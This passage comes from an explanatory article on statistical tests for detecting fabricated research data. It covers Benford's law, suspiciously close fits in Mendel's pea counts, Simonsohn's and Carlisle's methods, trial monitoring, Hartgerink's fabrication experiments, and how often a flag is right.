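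The preferred test compares the average digit with the average predicted by Benford's law. For both first and second digits, it flagged only the two retracted papers. The ordinary chi-square test on first digits gave statistics of 251 and 297 for the retracted papers, but it also flagged one comparison paper, which had a statistic of 18.9. The retracted datasets contained unexplained duplicate values, so the tests had probably detected copying rather than numbers invented one by one.

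However, the retracted papers supplied 1,063 and 1,436 times, and the comparison datasets only 106, 164 and 316, so the tests were much more likely to detect a departure of a given size in the retracted papers. In the smallest comparison dataset, the average second digit was off by 0.48, more than in either retracted paper (0.27 and 0.38), but with only 106 numbers, chance could explain that.

A larger trial looked at billing fraud in Germany, which paid test centres for each COVID-19 test during the pandemic. Some centres billed for tests they never did. In *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection*, Bosnjak, Dahm and colleagues (2024) analysed the daily test numbers that 907 centres in one city reported. They flagged roughly the tenth of eligible centres with the most uneven digits, and health authorities then investigated the flagged centres they had not already suspected.

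| | First digits | Last digits |
|---|---|---|
| Centres flagged | 67 | 52 |
| Already under suspicion | 10 | 8 |
| New suspicion supported by the investigation | 12 (17.9%) | 18 (34.6%) |
| New suspicion not supported | 45 | 26 |

The last-digit test did better than the first-digit test, perhaps because centres that make up their daily totals tend to choose round numbers. Bosnjak and colleagues acknowledge that the first-digit test was poorly suited to many centres because they reported similar numbers every day. Both tests missed most of the 93 centres that the authorities already suspected. The study also can't show how much better the tests were than picking centres at random, since nobody investigated a random sample of the unflagged ones. The tests worked best when combined with two other methods, which looked for unusually high test numbers and unusually few positive results. Investigators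 found support for new suspicions at 25 (41%) of the 61 centres flagged by at least two of the four methods.

Another weakness of Benford's law is that people may follow it without trying. In a 2007 study that Eckhartt and Ruxton cite, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann found that people could invent statistical results with plausible first digits. Their second digits were less convincing, so Diekmann recommended testing those instead. Crone and Green describe the wider evidence as mixed, with invented numbers passing the test in some experiments and failing it in others.

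Second digits are harder to test than first digits. Benford's law predicts that 12.0% of them are 0 and 8.5% are 9, which is close to an even spread. If a fabricator spreads digits evenly, a checker needs more than thirty times as many numbers to detect it from the second digits as from the first. Anyone who knows the law can also write a program that generates numbers that follow it at every digit position.

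### How large is the departure?

The chi-square total grows with the amount of data. If the notebook with a total of 18.4 had contained 1,000 counts with the same shares of each digit, the total would have been 184. Real data rarely follow Benford's law exactly, so with enough numbers almost any genuine dataset will fail the test.

Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, proposes reporting the size of the departure as well. The measure, called the equivalent contamination proportion, starts with an imaginary dataset of the same size that follows Benford's law. It asks what share of the numbers, f, someone would have to replace with numbers whose first digits are evenly spread to produce the observed chi-square total on average. For n numbers, the expected total is approximately

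8 + 3.6f + 0.40(n − 1)f².

A checker can estimate the contaminated fraction, f, by setting the expected total equal to the observed total and solving for f. A total of 18 from 5,000 numbers is statistically significant but gives an estimate of only about 7% contamination, while a total of 14 from 100 numbers is not significant but gives an estimate of 34.6%. With a million numbers, contamination of just 0.43% makes the expected total significant.

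The measure is still uncertain in small samples. About 8% of honest datasets that follow Benford's law would reach a total of 14 by luck, so the 34.6% may be due to chance. The measure also doesn't estimate how many numbers someone invented, because a fabricator may not spread digits evenly and genuine data may depart from the law for other reasons.

The formula does help with the lopsided comparison in Eckhartt and Ruxton's study. For their first-digit results, it gives 75% and 71% for the retracted papers, and 4%, 12% and 38% for the others. Sample size therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, although the 38% came from a paper that nobody had publicly questioned.

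## Results that vary too little or do not move together

Digit tests flag numbers that fit an expected pattern badly, but a fit can also be suspiciously close, because chance should push real results some distance from even a correct prediction. The most famous accusation of this kind concerns Gregor Mendel, whose pea experiments in the 1850s and 1860s founded genetics. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher accepted Mendel's theory but concluded that someone had falsified most of the data.

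### Mendel's peas

Mendel crossed plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled ones, then let the hybrids fertilise themselves. His theory predicts that three-quarters of the resulting seeds will be round. That is about 5,493 of the 7,324 seeds he examined, and he counted 5,474. A count like this typically varies by about 37 through chance, so a difference of 19 is unremarkable. The chi-square value is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831 = 0.26, compared with an average of 1 when the theory is correct.

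One low value proves nothing, but a long series of experiments should include some high values too. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, added up the values for all the experiments:

| Experiments | Average total if the theory is right | Mendel's total |
|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.8 |
| Egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 |
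| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.3 |
| Single plants given as examples | 20 | 12.5 |
| All | 84 | 41.6 |

Honest counting would give a total this low only about 7 times in 100,000.

Fisher also found that one of Mendel's results matched the predicted ratio even though Mendel's method should have skewed it. Mendel's theory says that two-thirds of the plants showing a dominant trait, such as coloured flowers, carry a hidden factor for the other form, white. To find these carriers, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and looked for any that showed the hidden form. But each offspring of a carrier has a 75% chance of not showing it, so all ten will fail to show it 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of the time, and Mendel would have mistaken those carriers for non-carriers. Among 600 plants, he should therefore have counted about 222 non-carriers instead of the 200 his theory predicted, but he reported 201.

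Fisher put the chance of such a fortunate deviation at 1 in 29. A larger experiment appeared to have the same problem, and the chance for the two together was 1 in 444. This is in some ways more troubling than the low chi-square total, since we wouldn't expect genuine counts to match a mistaken prediction. Fisher suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. He also explained that invented data tend to fit too well because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations.

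Mendel's defenders have published dozens of replies. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, confirmed Fisher's calculation with a million simulated repetitions, then offered an innocent explanation. Mendel may have repeated an experiment whenever the fit looked poor (a p-value below about 0.2) and reported only the better result. He would have repeated about one experiment in five. Under this rule, about a third of simulated totals are as low as Mendel's or lower. Mendel did mention experiments whose results he left out, and he did repeat one that gave a poor ratio of 60:40, getting 65:35 the second time. However, he published both of those results, so the explanation requires that he repeated other experiments and left out the worse results without saying so.

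Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, go further and argue that the data contain nothing remarkable. They point out that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants, in which case Fisher was wrong to treat the results as independent. They also doubt that every family had exactly ten offspring, because some seeds fail to grow. But smaller families would hide more carriers and make Mendel's count of 201 even less likely, so this objection helps Mendel only if he sowed spare seeds. They make a better point about the larger experiment, where Mendel could easily have checked more than ten offspring per family because flower colour shows early in the stems of seedlings.

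Ellis and colleagues also recalculated the chi-square total. An earlier analysis had found 48.9 for 84 ratios, and theirs gives 86 to 91 for 88 ratios, almost exactly what chance predicts. The difference comes from four plants that contribute about 41 to the total. Mendel had picked them out of roughly 500 because they were extreme. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that plants chosen this way inflate the total, which seems serious. Mendel's counts probably do fit the expected ratios too closely, but selective reporting could account for much of that without any invented counts.

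### Standard deviations that barely differ

In *Just post it*, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn (2012) applied similar reasoning to experiments in which nobody had predicted an exact number. He began with a paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, which claimed that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants went up onto a theatre stage, went down into the orchestra pit or stayed where they were, and then poured hot sauce for someone else to taste. The average amounts were very different, at 39.74 grams on the stage, 85.74 in the pit and 65.73 in the control group. But the standard deviations of the three groups, each with 15 people, were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

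An SD calculated from 15 people is only an estimate, and another 15 people would give a different one. Its typical error is roughly SD/√(2n), which here is 25.11/√30, or about 4.6 grams. Yet the three SDs all lie within about 1.1 grams of one another. Simonsohn measured how unusual this is by simulation:

1. Calculate the SD of the three SDs. It is 0.54.
2. Have a computer draw three groups of 15 random values from bell-shaped distributions with the reported averages. Give all three distributions the same true SD, 25.11. This favours the researchers, because true SDs cannot be more alike than identical.
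3. Calculate the SD of the three simulated SDs.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and count how often the result is 0.54 or less.

Only 1.3% of the simulations produced SDs that similar. That alone is weak grounds for an accusation, since one honest experiment in 77 would have SDs that similar by chance. The figures for the paper's other two experiments were 5.3% and 2.6%. Simonsohn divided the spread of each experiment's SDs by their typical error, which put grams of sauce and minutes of effort on the same scale, and averaged the three results. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had SDs as similar overall.

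Simonsohn had noticed the similarity before testing it, which makes any p-value look more impressive than it is. He therefore looked for the same pattern in other papers. An earlier paper by Sanna had SDs so alike that he put the chance of such similarity below 1 in 58 billion. Other researchers who used similar tasks reported far more varied SDs, so the tasks were unlikely to be the cause. In Sanna's raw data, the gap between the highest and lowest value in each group was also oddly similar within each experiment. It was 10, 10 and 10 in one, 76, 76 and 74 in another, and 28, 26 and 28 in the third. Highest and lowest values depend on single participants, so they normally vary even more than SDs do.

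### Averages that barely differ

Simonsohn's other case concerned Dirk Smeesters, a professor of consumer behaviour at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and this time the averages were too similar. Smeesters had handed 169 people instructions in a red, blue or white folder, asked them to write about a person such as Albert Einstein or Kate Moss, and then given them 20 general-knowledge questions. These variations made twelve groups, and he predicted that six would do well and six badly.

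| Prediction | Average number of correct answers in each group |
|---|---|
| Low | 9.07, 9.43, 9.43, 9.56, 9.64, 9.78 |
| High | 11.43, 11.71, 11.77, 11.85, 12.00, 12.07 |

With about 14 people per group and standard deviations near 3, the averages of six groups would typically spread over about two points even if the groups had identical ability. The two sets of averages here spread over only 0.7 and 0.6 points. Simonsohn's simulations produced averages this similar only 21 times in 100,000.

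The individual scores were also too evenly spread. In a group of 14, several people will often have the same score by chance, but in Smeesters' data no more than three people in any group shared a score. Simonsohn added up how many times the most common score appeared in each group, and only 21 of 100,000 simulations gave a total as low. In the simulations, how evenly the scores were spread had little to do with how similar the averages were, so this was nearly independent evidence. None of the simulations matched the data on both measures.

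*Stats Can Trip Up Scientific Data Fabricators* (Gever, 2012) reports that Smeesters denied inventing data but admitted leaving out data points that undercut his hypotheses. He said he had lost the raw files in a computer crash. He resigned after a university committee said it had no confidence in the studies' integrity. Simonsohn argues that leaving out data can't explain the pattern. Removing extreme scores pulls averages together, but it also shrinks the SDs. Because the test measures the gaps between averages relative to the SDs, the remaining gaps would look larger than chance predicts.

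In *Fake Data*, Simonsohn (2014) compares Smeesters's results with Mendel's. Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios, so repeating disappointing experiments would push his results towards those ratios. Smeesters needed the high groups to score higher than the low groups, but his theory didn't require the six low groups to match each other. Selective reporting can make results suspiciously close to what a researcher wants, but it is a poor explanation for suspicious similarity that doesn't support the hypothesis.

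Fabrication explains that second kind of closeness much better. Someone inventing the hot-sauce experiment would think mainly about how much more sauce people pour in the pit than on the stage. They would also have to invent three SDs, and a value that seems reasonable for one group seems reasonable for the others. They would have little reason to think about how much the SDs differ from one another, because the paper never reports this and its argument doesn't depend on it. Even a fabricator who does think about it may make the SDs too similar, because people tend to expect small samples to resemble the population closely. Students who invent coin tosses avoid long runs for the same reason.

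### Groups that should differ by chance

Medical trials are an especially good place to look for this mistake. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment, so any differences between the groups before treatment are due to luck. The published paper usually begins with a baseline table, which compares the groups' age, weight and other features before treatment. Fabricators often make the groups nearly identical because they misjudge how similar real groups are, as Barnett (2025) explains in *Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud*. Some overcorrect and make the groups too different.

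John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, turned this into a test. For each row of the table, he calculates the p-value for the difference between the groups. If only chance separates them, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so about a tenth should lie between 0.9 and 1. Too many near 1 means the groups are more similar than chance would make them, and too many near 0 means they are more different.

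He then combines the p-values into one number. Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, gives an example with five p-values: 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each p-value into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. This gives 1.64, 0.99, −0.18, 0.67 and 1.41.
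2. Add them up. The total is 4.54.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of p-values, √5, to get 2.03.
4. Find the chance of a score at least this high on the bell curve, which is 0.021.

About one honest trial in 50 would have groups this similar. Five more p-values of similar size lower the chance to 0.0018. Like Simonsohn's test, the method gets most of its strength from combining small oddities.

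The method became widely known through the case of the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, who had published a long series of trials of drugs against nausea after surgery. Carlisle and others thought the data too tidy, according to *How one anaesthetist is fighting international medical research fraud* (the limbic). In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 of the trials together. Of the 33 variables he examined, 28 did not vary as chance predicts. For those 28, the probability of the mismatch arising by chance ranged from 1 in 25 to below 1 in 10³³. After further investigation, Fujii lost his university job and journals retracted 183 of his papers. Retraction Watch (2017) reports that other researchers used the method to identify problems in more than 30 papers by the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato.

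### Screening 5,087 trials

Fujii was already under suspicion when Carlisle tested his work. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, Carlisle (2017) then applied the method to 5,087 trials that eight journals had published since 2000, whether or not anyone suspected the trials. Six of the journals specialised in anaesthesia, and the other two were the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

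| | Trials not retracted (5,015) | Retracted trials (72) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1 (chance predicts 10%) | 763 (15.2%) | 31 (43%) |
| Below a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 82 (1.6%) | 8 (11%) |

At most about one trial should fall below the stricter threshold by chance, so something other than luck produced nearly all of the 90 that did. Seven of the eight retracted trials below that threshold were Fujii's. Carlisle also looked for authors with at least two trials below a looser threshold of 1 in 100. He found Fujii and two other anaesthesia researchers with many retractions, Joachim Boldt and Scott Reuben, along with 21 authors whose trials no journal had retracted.

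All eight journals showed the same excess of extreme results, even though the anaesthesia journals had retracted one trial in 55 and the two general journals one in 242. The general journals may have missed a lot of fraud, or much of the excess may have innocent causes that affect trials everywhere.

Brown examined three of the more suspicious trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a possible innocent cause for each. One trial, of a hepatitis drug for children, had a combined probability of 0.00002. But it had only three baseline measures, and one of them was the sum of the other two. Leaving out the sum raises the probability to 0.001, which is above the 1 in 10,000 threshold. In an epilepsy trial, one group's average on an IQ test was 92.0. Changing this to 103.0 gives almost exactly the p-value printed in the paper, so 92.0 may be a typing error. In a psoriasis trial,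 someone had apparently labelled SDs as standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and are much smaller. Carlisle converted them as if they were standard errors and got an SD of about 80 years for the patients' ages. With the labels corrected, nothing about the trial looks unusual. However, the epilepsy and psoriasis trials were never below the 1 in 10,000 threshold, so these errors do little to explain the 82 trials that were.

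As the hepatitis trial shows, the method's most general problem is that it treats baseline measures as independent when they are usually correlated. If one group happens to be heavier, it will probably have higher blood pressure too. Suppose each pair of z-scores from ten measures has a correlation of 0.3. The combined score then varies √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.9, times as much as the method assumes. If the scores otherwise follow a bell curve, about 1 in 40 honest trials will have groups flagged as "too similar" at the 1 in 10,000 level.

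Some trials also make their groups similar on purpose, for example by randomising older and younger patients separately so that both groups have the same mix of ages. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) lists this as a known limitation, along with correlated measures. The statistician Stephen Senn argued in a comment on Retraction Watch's report that some of the results might have innocent statistical explanations.

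Rounding and skewed data can also distort the p-values. If two groups of 100 people have average ages of 42.6 and 43.4, with SDs of 8.6, the p-value for the difference is about 0.5. If the paper rounds both averages to 43, the groups look identical and the p-value becomes 1. When a measure doesn't follow a bell curve, an SD may not be enough to reproduce the right p-value. For one measure, the hepatitis researchers got 0.035 with a test that doesn't assume a bell curve, while Carlisle's calculation from the averages and SDs gave about 0.10.

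Carlisle had anticipated several of these points. His paper lists error, correlation, separate randomisation of subgroups and poor methods alongside fraud as possible causes, and he noted that the hepatitis trial's scores were correlated. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been 'deliberately falsified'* (2017) quotes him saying that full investigation might turn up "plain simple mistakes" in some studies. But given earlier cases, he thought it likely that researchers had falsified some of the data.

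He also argued that some baseline data had to be wrong, since 43 of the unretracted trials had probabilities below 1 in 10¹⁵. That is convincing evidence of an error, but the error could be a single wrong label. In a group of 100, the standard error is a tenth of the SD. If a paper reports standard errors as SDs, an ordinary difference between groups of that size looks ten times larger than it should, and its probability can easily fall below 1 in 10¹⁵.

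Labelling mistakes of this kind make groups look too different, as did the apparent typing error in the epilepsy trial. Brown therefore suggests that overly similar groups are better evidence of fabrication. Fabricators want to show that randomisation worked, so they have little reason to invent a difference that a reviewer might question.

### Measurements that should move together

All of these tests compare groups on one measure at a time. Real measurements are also related to each other, and someone inventing data has to reproduce those relations. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k measures, so ten measures have 45 pairs and twenty have 190. A fabricator who fills in a spreadsheet one column at a time can give every column a believable average and SD but still get most of the relations between columns wrong.

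In another of Smeesters' studies, participants said how much they would pay for each of two black T-shirts with very similar designs. People who have more money, or who like T-shirts more, should offer more for both. But Simonsohn found a correlation of −0.67 between the two prices, so people who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other. When he repeated the study with the same shirts, the correlation was +0.80.

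*"Just Posting It" works, leads to new retraction in Psychology* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes a paper about estimating the size of coins that had the same weakness. Participants' ratings of shame and embarrassment correlated at −0.27, and their ratings of fear and anxiety at −0.01, although people who strongly feel one emotion in either pair usually feel the other too. The paper's two experiments, with 25 and 24 people, also produced nearly identical sets of size estimates. The corresponding author said that a former research assistant had collected the data, and that the estimates looked alike because the assistant had sorted them. But sorting changes only the order of the numbers, and the suspicious feature was how often each one appeared. The journal retracted the paper.

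A checker needs some idea of the right correlation to detect a wrong one. Anyone can guess that the prices of two similar T-shirts should rise together, but few people could say how strongly two blood proteins should be related. In a drug trial run at many hospitals, the checker doesn't need to know the right values, because each hospital can be compared with all the others, which provide the reference distribution.

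This practice is called central statistical monitoring, and American and European drug regulators both recommend it. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 papers on the methods. Some checks look for hospitals where patients vary too little, or where repeated measurements of the same patient agree too closely. Others compare last digits, or look for hospitals where the correlations between measures differ from those elsewhere.

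A measure called the Mahalanobis distance can catch individual patients whose numbers don't go together. Suppose doctors take each patient's blood pressure twice, and across the trial the two readings have a correlation r of 0.8. If a patient's readings are a and b SDs from the average, the distance D is given by

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

A patient who is 1.5 SDs above average both times has D² = 2.5, which is unremarkable. A patient who is 1.5 SDs above average the first time and 1.5 below the second has D² = 22.5. Among real patients whose readings follow a bell curve, a value that high occurs about once in 77,000 cases. Each reading looks normal by itself, so checking one column at a time would miss the problem.

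Running dozens of tests at every hospital produces too many p-values for anyone to read. One solution is to combine each hospital's p-values into a single score, their weighted geometric mean, so that inspectors can visit the lowest-scoring hospitals first. A low score can have a legitimate cause, such as sicker patients or different equipment, so someone with medical knowledge has to work out whether the difference makes sense.

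The method also depends on having other hospitals to compare. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CluePoints SMART, a system that compares data across the sites of an ongoing trial. In 2024 its maker signed a three-year agreement with the US Food and Drug Administration to develop AI tools for overseeing trials. Mo, Arora and colleagues note that tools like this can do little for a trial at a single centre. Such tools also can't detect a problem that all the hospitals share, such as a faulty model of blood-pressure monitor.

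## How well the tests work and what a flag proves

Famous cases like those of Smeesters and Fujii can make the tests look more powerful than they are, because nobody writes about the frauds that a test missed. To measure how often a test is right, a researcher needs two collections of data on the same subject, one invented and one almost certainly genuine. Chris Hartgerink and three colleagues assembled such collections twice for *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), and Hartgerink's thesis gives the full results.

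### Paying psychologists to invent data

The first experiment used anchoring, the way people's guesses drift towards a number they have just seen. In a classic example, people say whether African countries make up more or less than 10% of the United Nations, and then guess the true share. Their average guess is 25%, but it rises to 45% when the question mentions 65% instead. For genuine data, the team used results from 36 laboratories that had asked four questions of this kind for Many Labs, a large project that repeats well-known experiments. The questions covered the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The data are public and many people shared the credit, so no laboratory had much to gain by cheating.

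The team then emailed 1,000 psychologists, and 39 of them invented results for the same four questions. They could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose data looked most genuine could win another $50. They knew the team would run statistical tests on their numbers, but not which ones. For each question, they made up an average and an SD for four groups (men and women, each with a low and a high anchor), which came to 32 numbers in all. Each group had 25 imaginary people. The numbers had to show an anchoring effect, no difference between men and women, and no interaction (the anchor had to affect both sexes equally). A spreadsheet ran the significance tests as they typed and showed a tick when a result met the requirement.

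The table lists a set as flagged when its p-value is below 0.01. The tests for similar SDs have two results because the team measured the spread of the SDs in two ways, by standard deviation and by range.

| Test | AUROC | Invented sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-values too close to 1, men against women | 0.50 | 12 | 6 |
| p-values too close to 1, interaction | 0.52 | 11 | 8 |
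| SDs too similar, all 16 together | 0.26 / 0.54 | 0 / 39 | 0 / 36 |
| SDs too similar, like compared with like | 0.76 / 0.83 | 9 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Planned combination of p-values and SDs | 0.58 | 19 | 16 |
| Anchoring effect too large | 0.73 to 0.76 | no threshold | no threshold |

The p-value tests did no better than guessing. Like Carlisle's method, they check for groups that differ less than chance predicts. But the fabricators could see every p-value in the spreadsheet and could adjust their numbers until the p-values looked natural. Hartgerink points out that in past fraud cases such tests had worked on features the fabricator could not see as directly, such as the similarity of averages across several papers.

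The planned test of the SDs treated all 16 as estimates of the same true spread, although some were in miles and others in numbers of babies. It flagged either no set or every set, depending on how the team measured the differences. The test improved once the team compared SDs only within the same question and anchor. However, the team tried 28 versions of the test and had planned only one, so the best AUROC, 0.83, is probably too high. Its margin of error also looks larger than the thesis's figure of about 0.03 either way, since a standard formula for 75 datasets gives about 0.09.

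The invented anchoring effects were often too large, with a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.66 in the genuine data. On each question, between 54% and 67% of the invented effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones. A checker who flagged only effects above the genuine maximum would have caught more than half of the fabricators and would wrongly flag only about one in 37 new genuine laboratories. The SD test caught nine of 39 fabricators (23%), although it too might have done better with a threshold based on the genuine data. Effect size has a lower AUROC than the SD test because the remaining fabricators tended to invent effects smaller than the genuine ones.

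### Inventing 25 people at a time

The second experiment used more detailed data from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. They answer more slowly when the word "red" appears in green than when it appears in red. The genuine data came from 21 groups of participants in a later Many Labs project. To get fabricated data, the team invited 80 Dutch and Flemish researchers who had published on the task, but only two took part, so it emailed 1,659 people at Dutch psychology departments. In the end, 28 researchers each invented data for 25 participants, giving each participant an average reaction time and an SD for matching and for mismatched words, or 100 numbers in all. They received €100 each, with another €100 for the best three, and could work on the data until they were interviewed about how they had invented it.

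| Test | AUROC | Invented sets flagged (of 28) | Genuine sets flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits of the averages | 0.02 and 0.04 | 28 | 21 |
| First digits of the SDs | 0.16 and 0.55 | 18 and 19 | 21 and 13 |
| Last digits | 0.38 to 0.51 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Unusual correlations | 0.55 to 0.83 | not reported | not reported |
| SDs too similar | 1.00 | 28 | 21 |
| Ten tests combined | 0.96 | 28 | 21 |
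| Stroop effect too large | 0.98 | no threshold | no threshold |

An AUROC of 0.02 means that in 98% of pairs, the genuine set looked more suspicious than the invented one. Benford's law doesn't fit reaction times, and the invented averages came closer to it because they were more spread out than the real ones.

The last digits of the invented numbers were nearly as random as those of the genuine ones. But each test on an invented set used only 25 numbers, half the usual minimum, so it could have detected only a very strong preference for certain digits. Last digits were more useful in the study of German test centres, which had reported daily totals.

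The similarity of people's standard deviations (SDs) within each set perfectly separated the genuine sets from the fabricated ones. Some people's reaction times vary much more than others', but the fabricators made their 25 imaginary people too alike. Correlations also helped, especially the one between a person's average and SD. However, the team calculated the normal range of correlations from the same 21 genuine sets it then tested, which made those sets look more normal than new ones would.

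The size of the Stroop effect distinguished invented from genuine data almost as well as the SDs did, and only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. The team hadn't planned this test, but the result agrees with the first experiment. A simple explanation is that a fabricator who needs a significant result has a reason to make the effect too large, and few people know how large the real one is.

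These results depend on an unbiased reference distribution. Many Labs published whatever its laboratories found, whereas journals tend to prefer large, significant effects. Hartgerink warns that comparing a suspect effect with the published literature would make it harder to tell invented results from genuine ones, because published effects, like invented ones, are too large.

### Why the genuine sets failed too

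In the second experiment, the SD test sorted every set correctly but gave every set a p-value of 0.006 or less. The usual thresholds of 0.05 or 0.01 would therefore have flagged all 21 genuine laboratories. The combined test had the same problem, with no p-value above 0.003.

A test can flag genuine data because a p-value measures how far the data are from a theoretical model, and genuine data may be far from it too. The model here assumes that everyone's reaction times are equally erratic and follow a bell curve. Suppose the genuine sets have p-values between 0.001 and 0.006 and the invented ones are all below 0.0001. A threshold of 0.05 would flag every set, while 0.0005 would flag only the invented ones. A checker can find the lower threshold only by first running the test on genuine data. Hartgerink therefore declined to recommend any fixed threshold and criticised large-scale screening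 with methods validated only on known frauds.

Tests that screen medical trials also flag honest ones. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, simulated honest trials and found that the usual test of p-values raised many false alarms when data were skewed or rounded, or when small trials reported percentages. Barnett's alternative model, which compares the differences between groups directly, raised fewer. But it caught only 16% of the tables in which Barnett had copied half of one group's averages and percentages into the other. When a program applied the model to 2,245 published trials, some of the tables it flagged had only an unusual layout or a reporting error.

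The rule in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (Hujoel and Hujoel, 2026) uses genuine data from the start. It compares how much patients' results vary in the two arms of a diabetes trial. It flags a trial if the difference is statistically significant and also lies outside the range expected from 175 trials that the researchers considered reliable. The second condition matters because 5% of honest trials would meet the first by chance. The rule flagged 19 of 226 trials, and a closer look raised further concerns about 18 of them.

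Those concerns aren't proof of fraud, and someone who already suspects a trial may find problems more easily. Hartgerink recommends giving flagged work to a second researcher who doesn't know what the test found. Hujoel and Hujoel acknowledge that nobody can properly measure what share of frauds their rule catches, because little is known about how people manipulate trial data. Their simulations covered one severe method, in which a fabricator replaces the worst results in the treatment group with copies of the best one.

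### Fabricators who used random number generators

Some of the fabricators had software generate random numbers for them, which should remove some of the traces that human intuition leaves. The two experiments disagree about how much this helped:

| | Used a generator | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: fabricators | 11 | 28 |
| AUROC for effect size (average of four questions) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
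| AUROC for similar SDs | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Second experiment: fabricators | 19 | 9 |
| AUROC for effect size | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| AUROC for similar SDs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People who used a generator invented more believable effects in the first experiment, but using one made no clear difference in the second. The groups were small, and the fabricators chose whether to use a generator, so those who did may simply have known more statistics.

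A generator adds realistic noise around whatever averages and spreads its user chooses. If the user specifies a Stroop effect twice as large as it should be, or gives 25 people the same true SD, the generated data will have that flaw. This may explain why the generators helped so little in the second experiment. Some participants had even based their invented data on real Many Labs data, and the tests still worked well overall.

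### Retracted papers compared with ordinary ones

People who invent data for a gift card may do it differently from researchers who invent data to advance their careers. Crone (2025) tested real cases in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, using 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data. The comparison group was 366 papers on similar subjects, usually from the same journal and year.

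| | Retracted papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Average and SD pairs that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| p-values that didn't match their test statistic | 5.87% | 9.27% |
| Mismatches that changed significance | 0.87% | 1.77% |
| Papers with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the two groups, and statcheck found fewer errors in the retracted papers. Crone suggests fraudsters take extra care to avoid suspicion. A simpler explanation is that many invented whole datasets and analysed them with ordinary software, which gets the arithmetic right. Many of the retracted papers were by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for 55 studies, so the results partly reflect one person's habits.

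The GRIM result is less certain than it looks. Papers seldom gave the size of each group, so Crone estimated it by dividing the total number of participants by the number of groups and rounding down. Crone suspects that wrong estimates hid some errors. However, a wrong group size usually makes a correct average fail the test, as it did in the paper about bitter drinks, so wrong estimates should have lowered the pass rates. Nobody has explained why only 11 of the 103 papers Crone could test contained an impossible average, compared with about half of the testable papers in Brown and Heathers's survey.

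Effect size did better, as it did in Hartgerink's experiments. The figures in the table are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Crone also compared each retracted paper with its own controls where there were enough numbers, and 19 of the 36 retracted papers had significantly larger effects. That is a true positive rate of about 53%, but Crone didn't run the same comparison on the control papers, so the false positive rate is unknown. Even the controls had large effects by the standards of psychology, where a typical d is about 0.3 to 0.4.

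Retracted papers are also frauds that somebody caught, possibly because their effects looked too good. Frauds with modest effects are more likely to remain in the literature, and Crone's controls may include a few of them.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. If b is the share of papers that are fraudulent (the base rate), t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

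(b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose 2% of papers are fraudulent, and a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 papers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about one in four. Hartgerink calculates that even if the test caught every fraud, only 29% of its flags would be right. (The thesis then describes about one flag in three as false, but the correct figure is about seven in ten.) Reducing false alarms would help far more. For nine flags in ten to be right, the test in the example would have to flag no more than about one sound paper in 550.

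No experiment so far comes close to showing such a low rate. In Hartgerink's first experiment, the best SD test flagged none of the 36 genuine sets, but a test that wrongly flags 8% of genuine sets would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. If the test's true false-positive rate were 8%, and it caught 23% of frauds as it did in the experiment, only about one flag in 18 would be right when 2% of sets are fraudulent.

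The true base rate is uncertain too. The 2% comes from surveys in which scientists admitted having fabricated or falsified data at least once, which is different from the share of papers with false data. Crone cites a study in which journals had retracted 0.82 of every 10,000 psychology papers for misconduct, but this leaves out undetected fraud.

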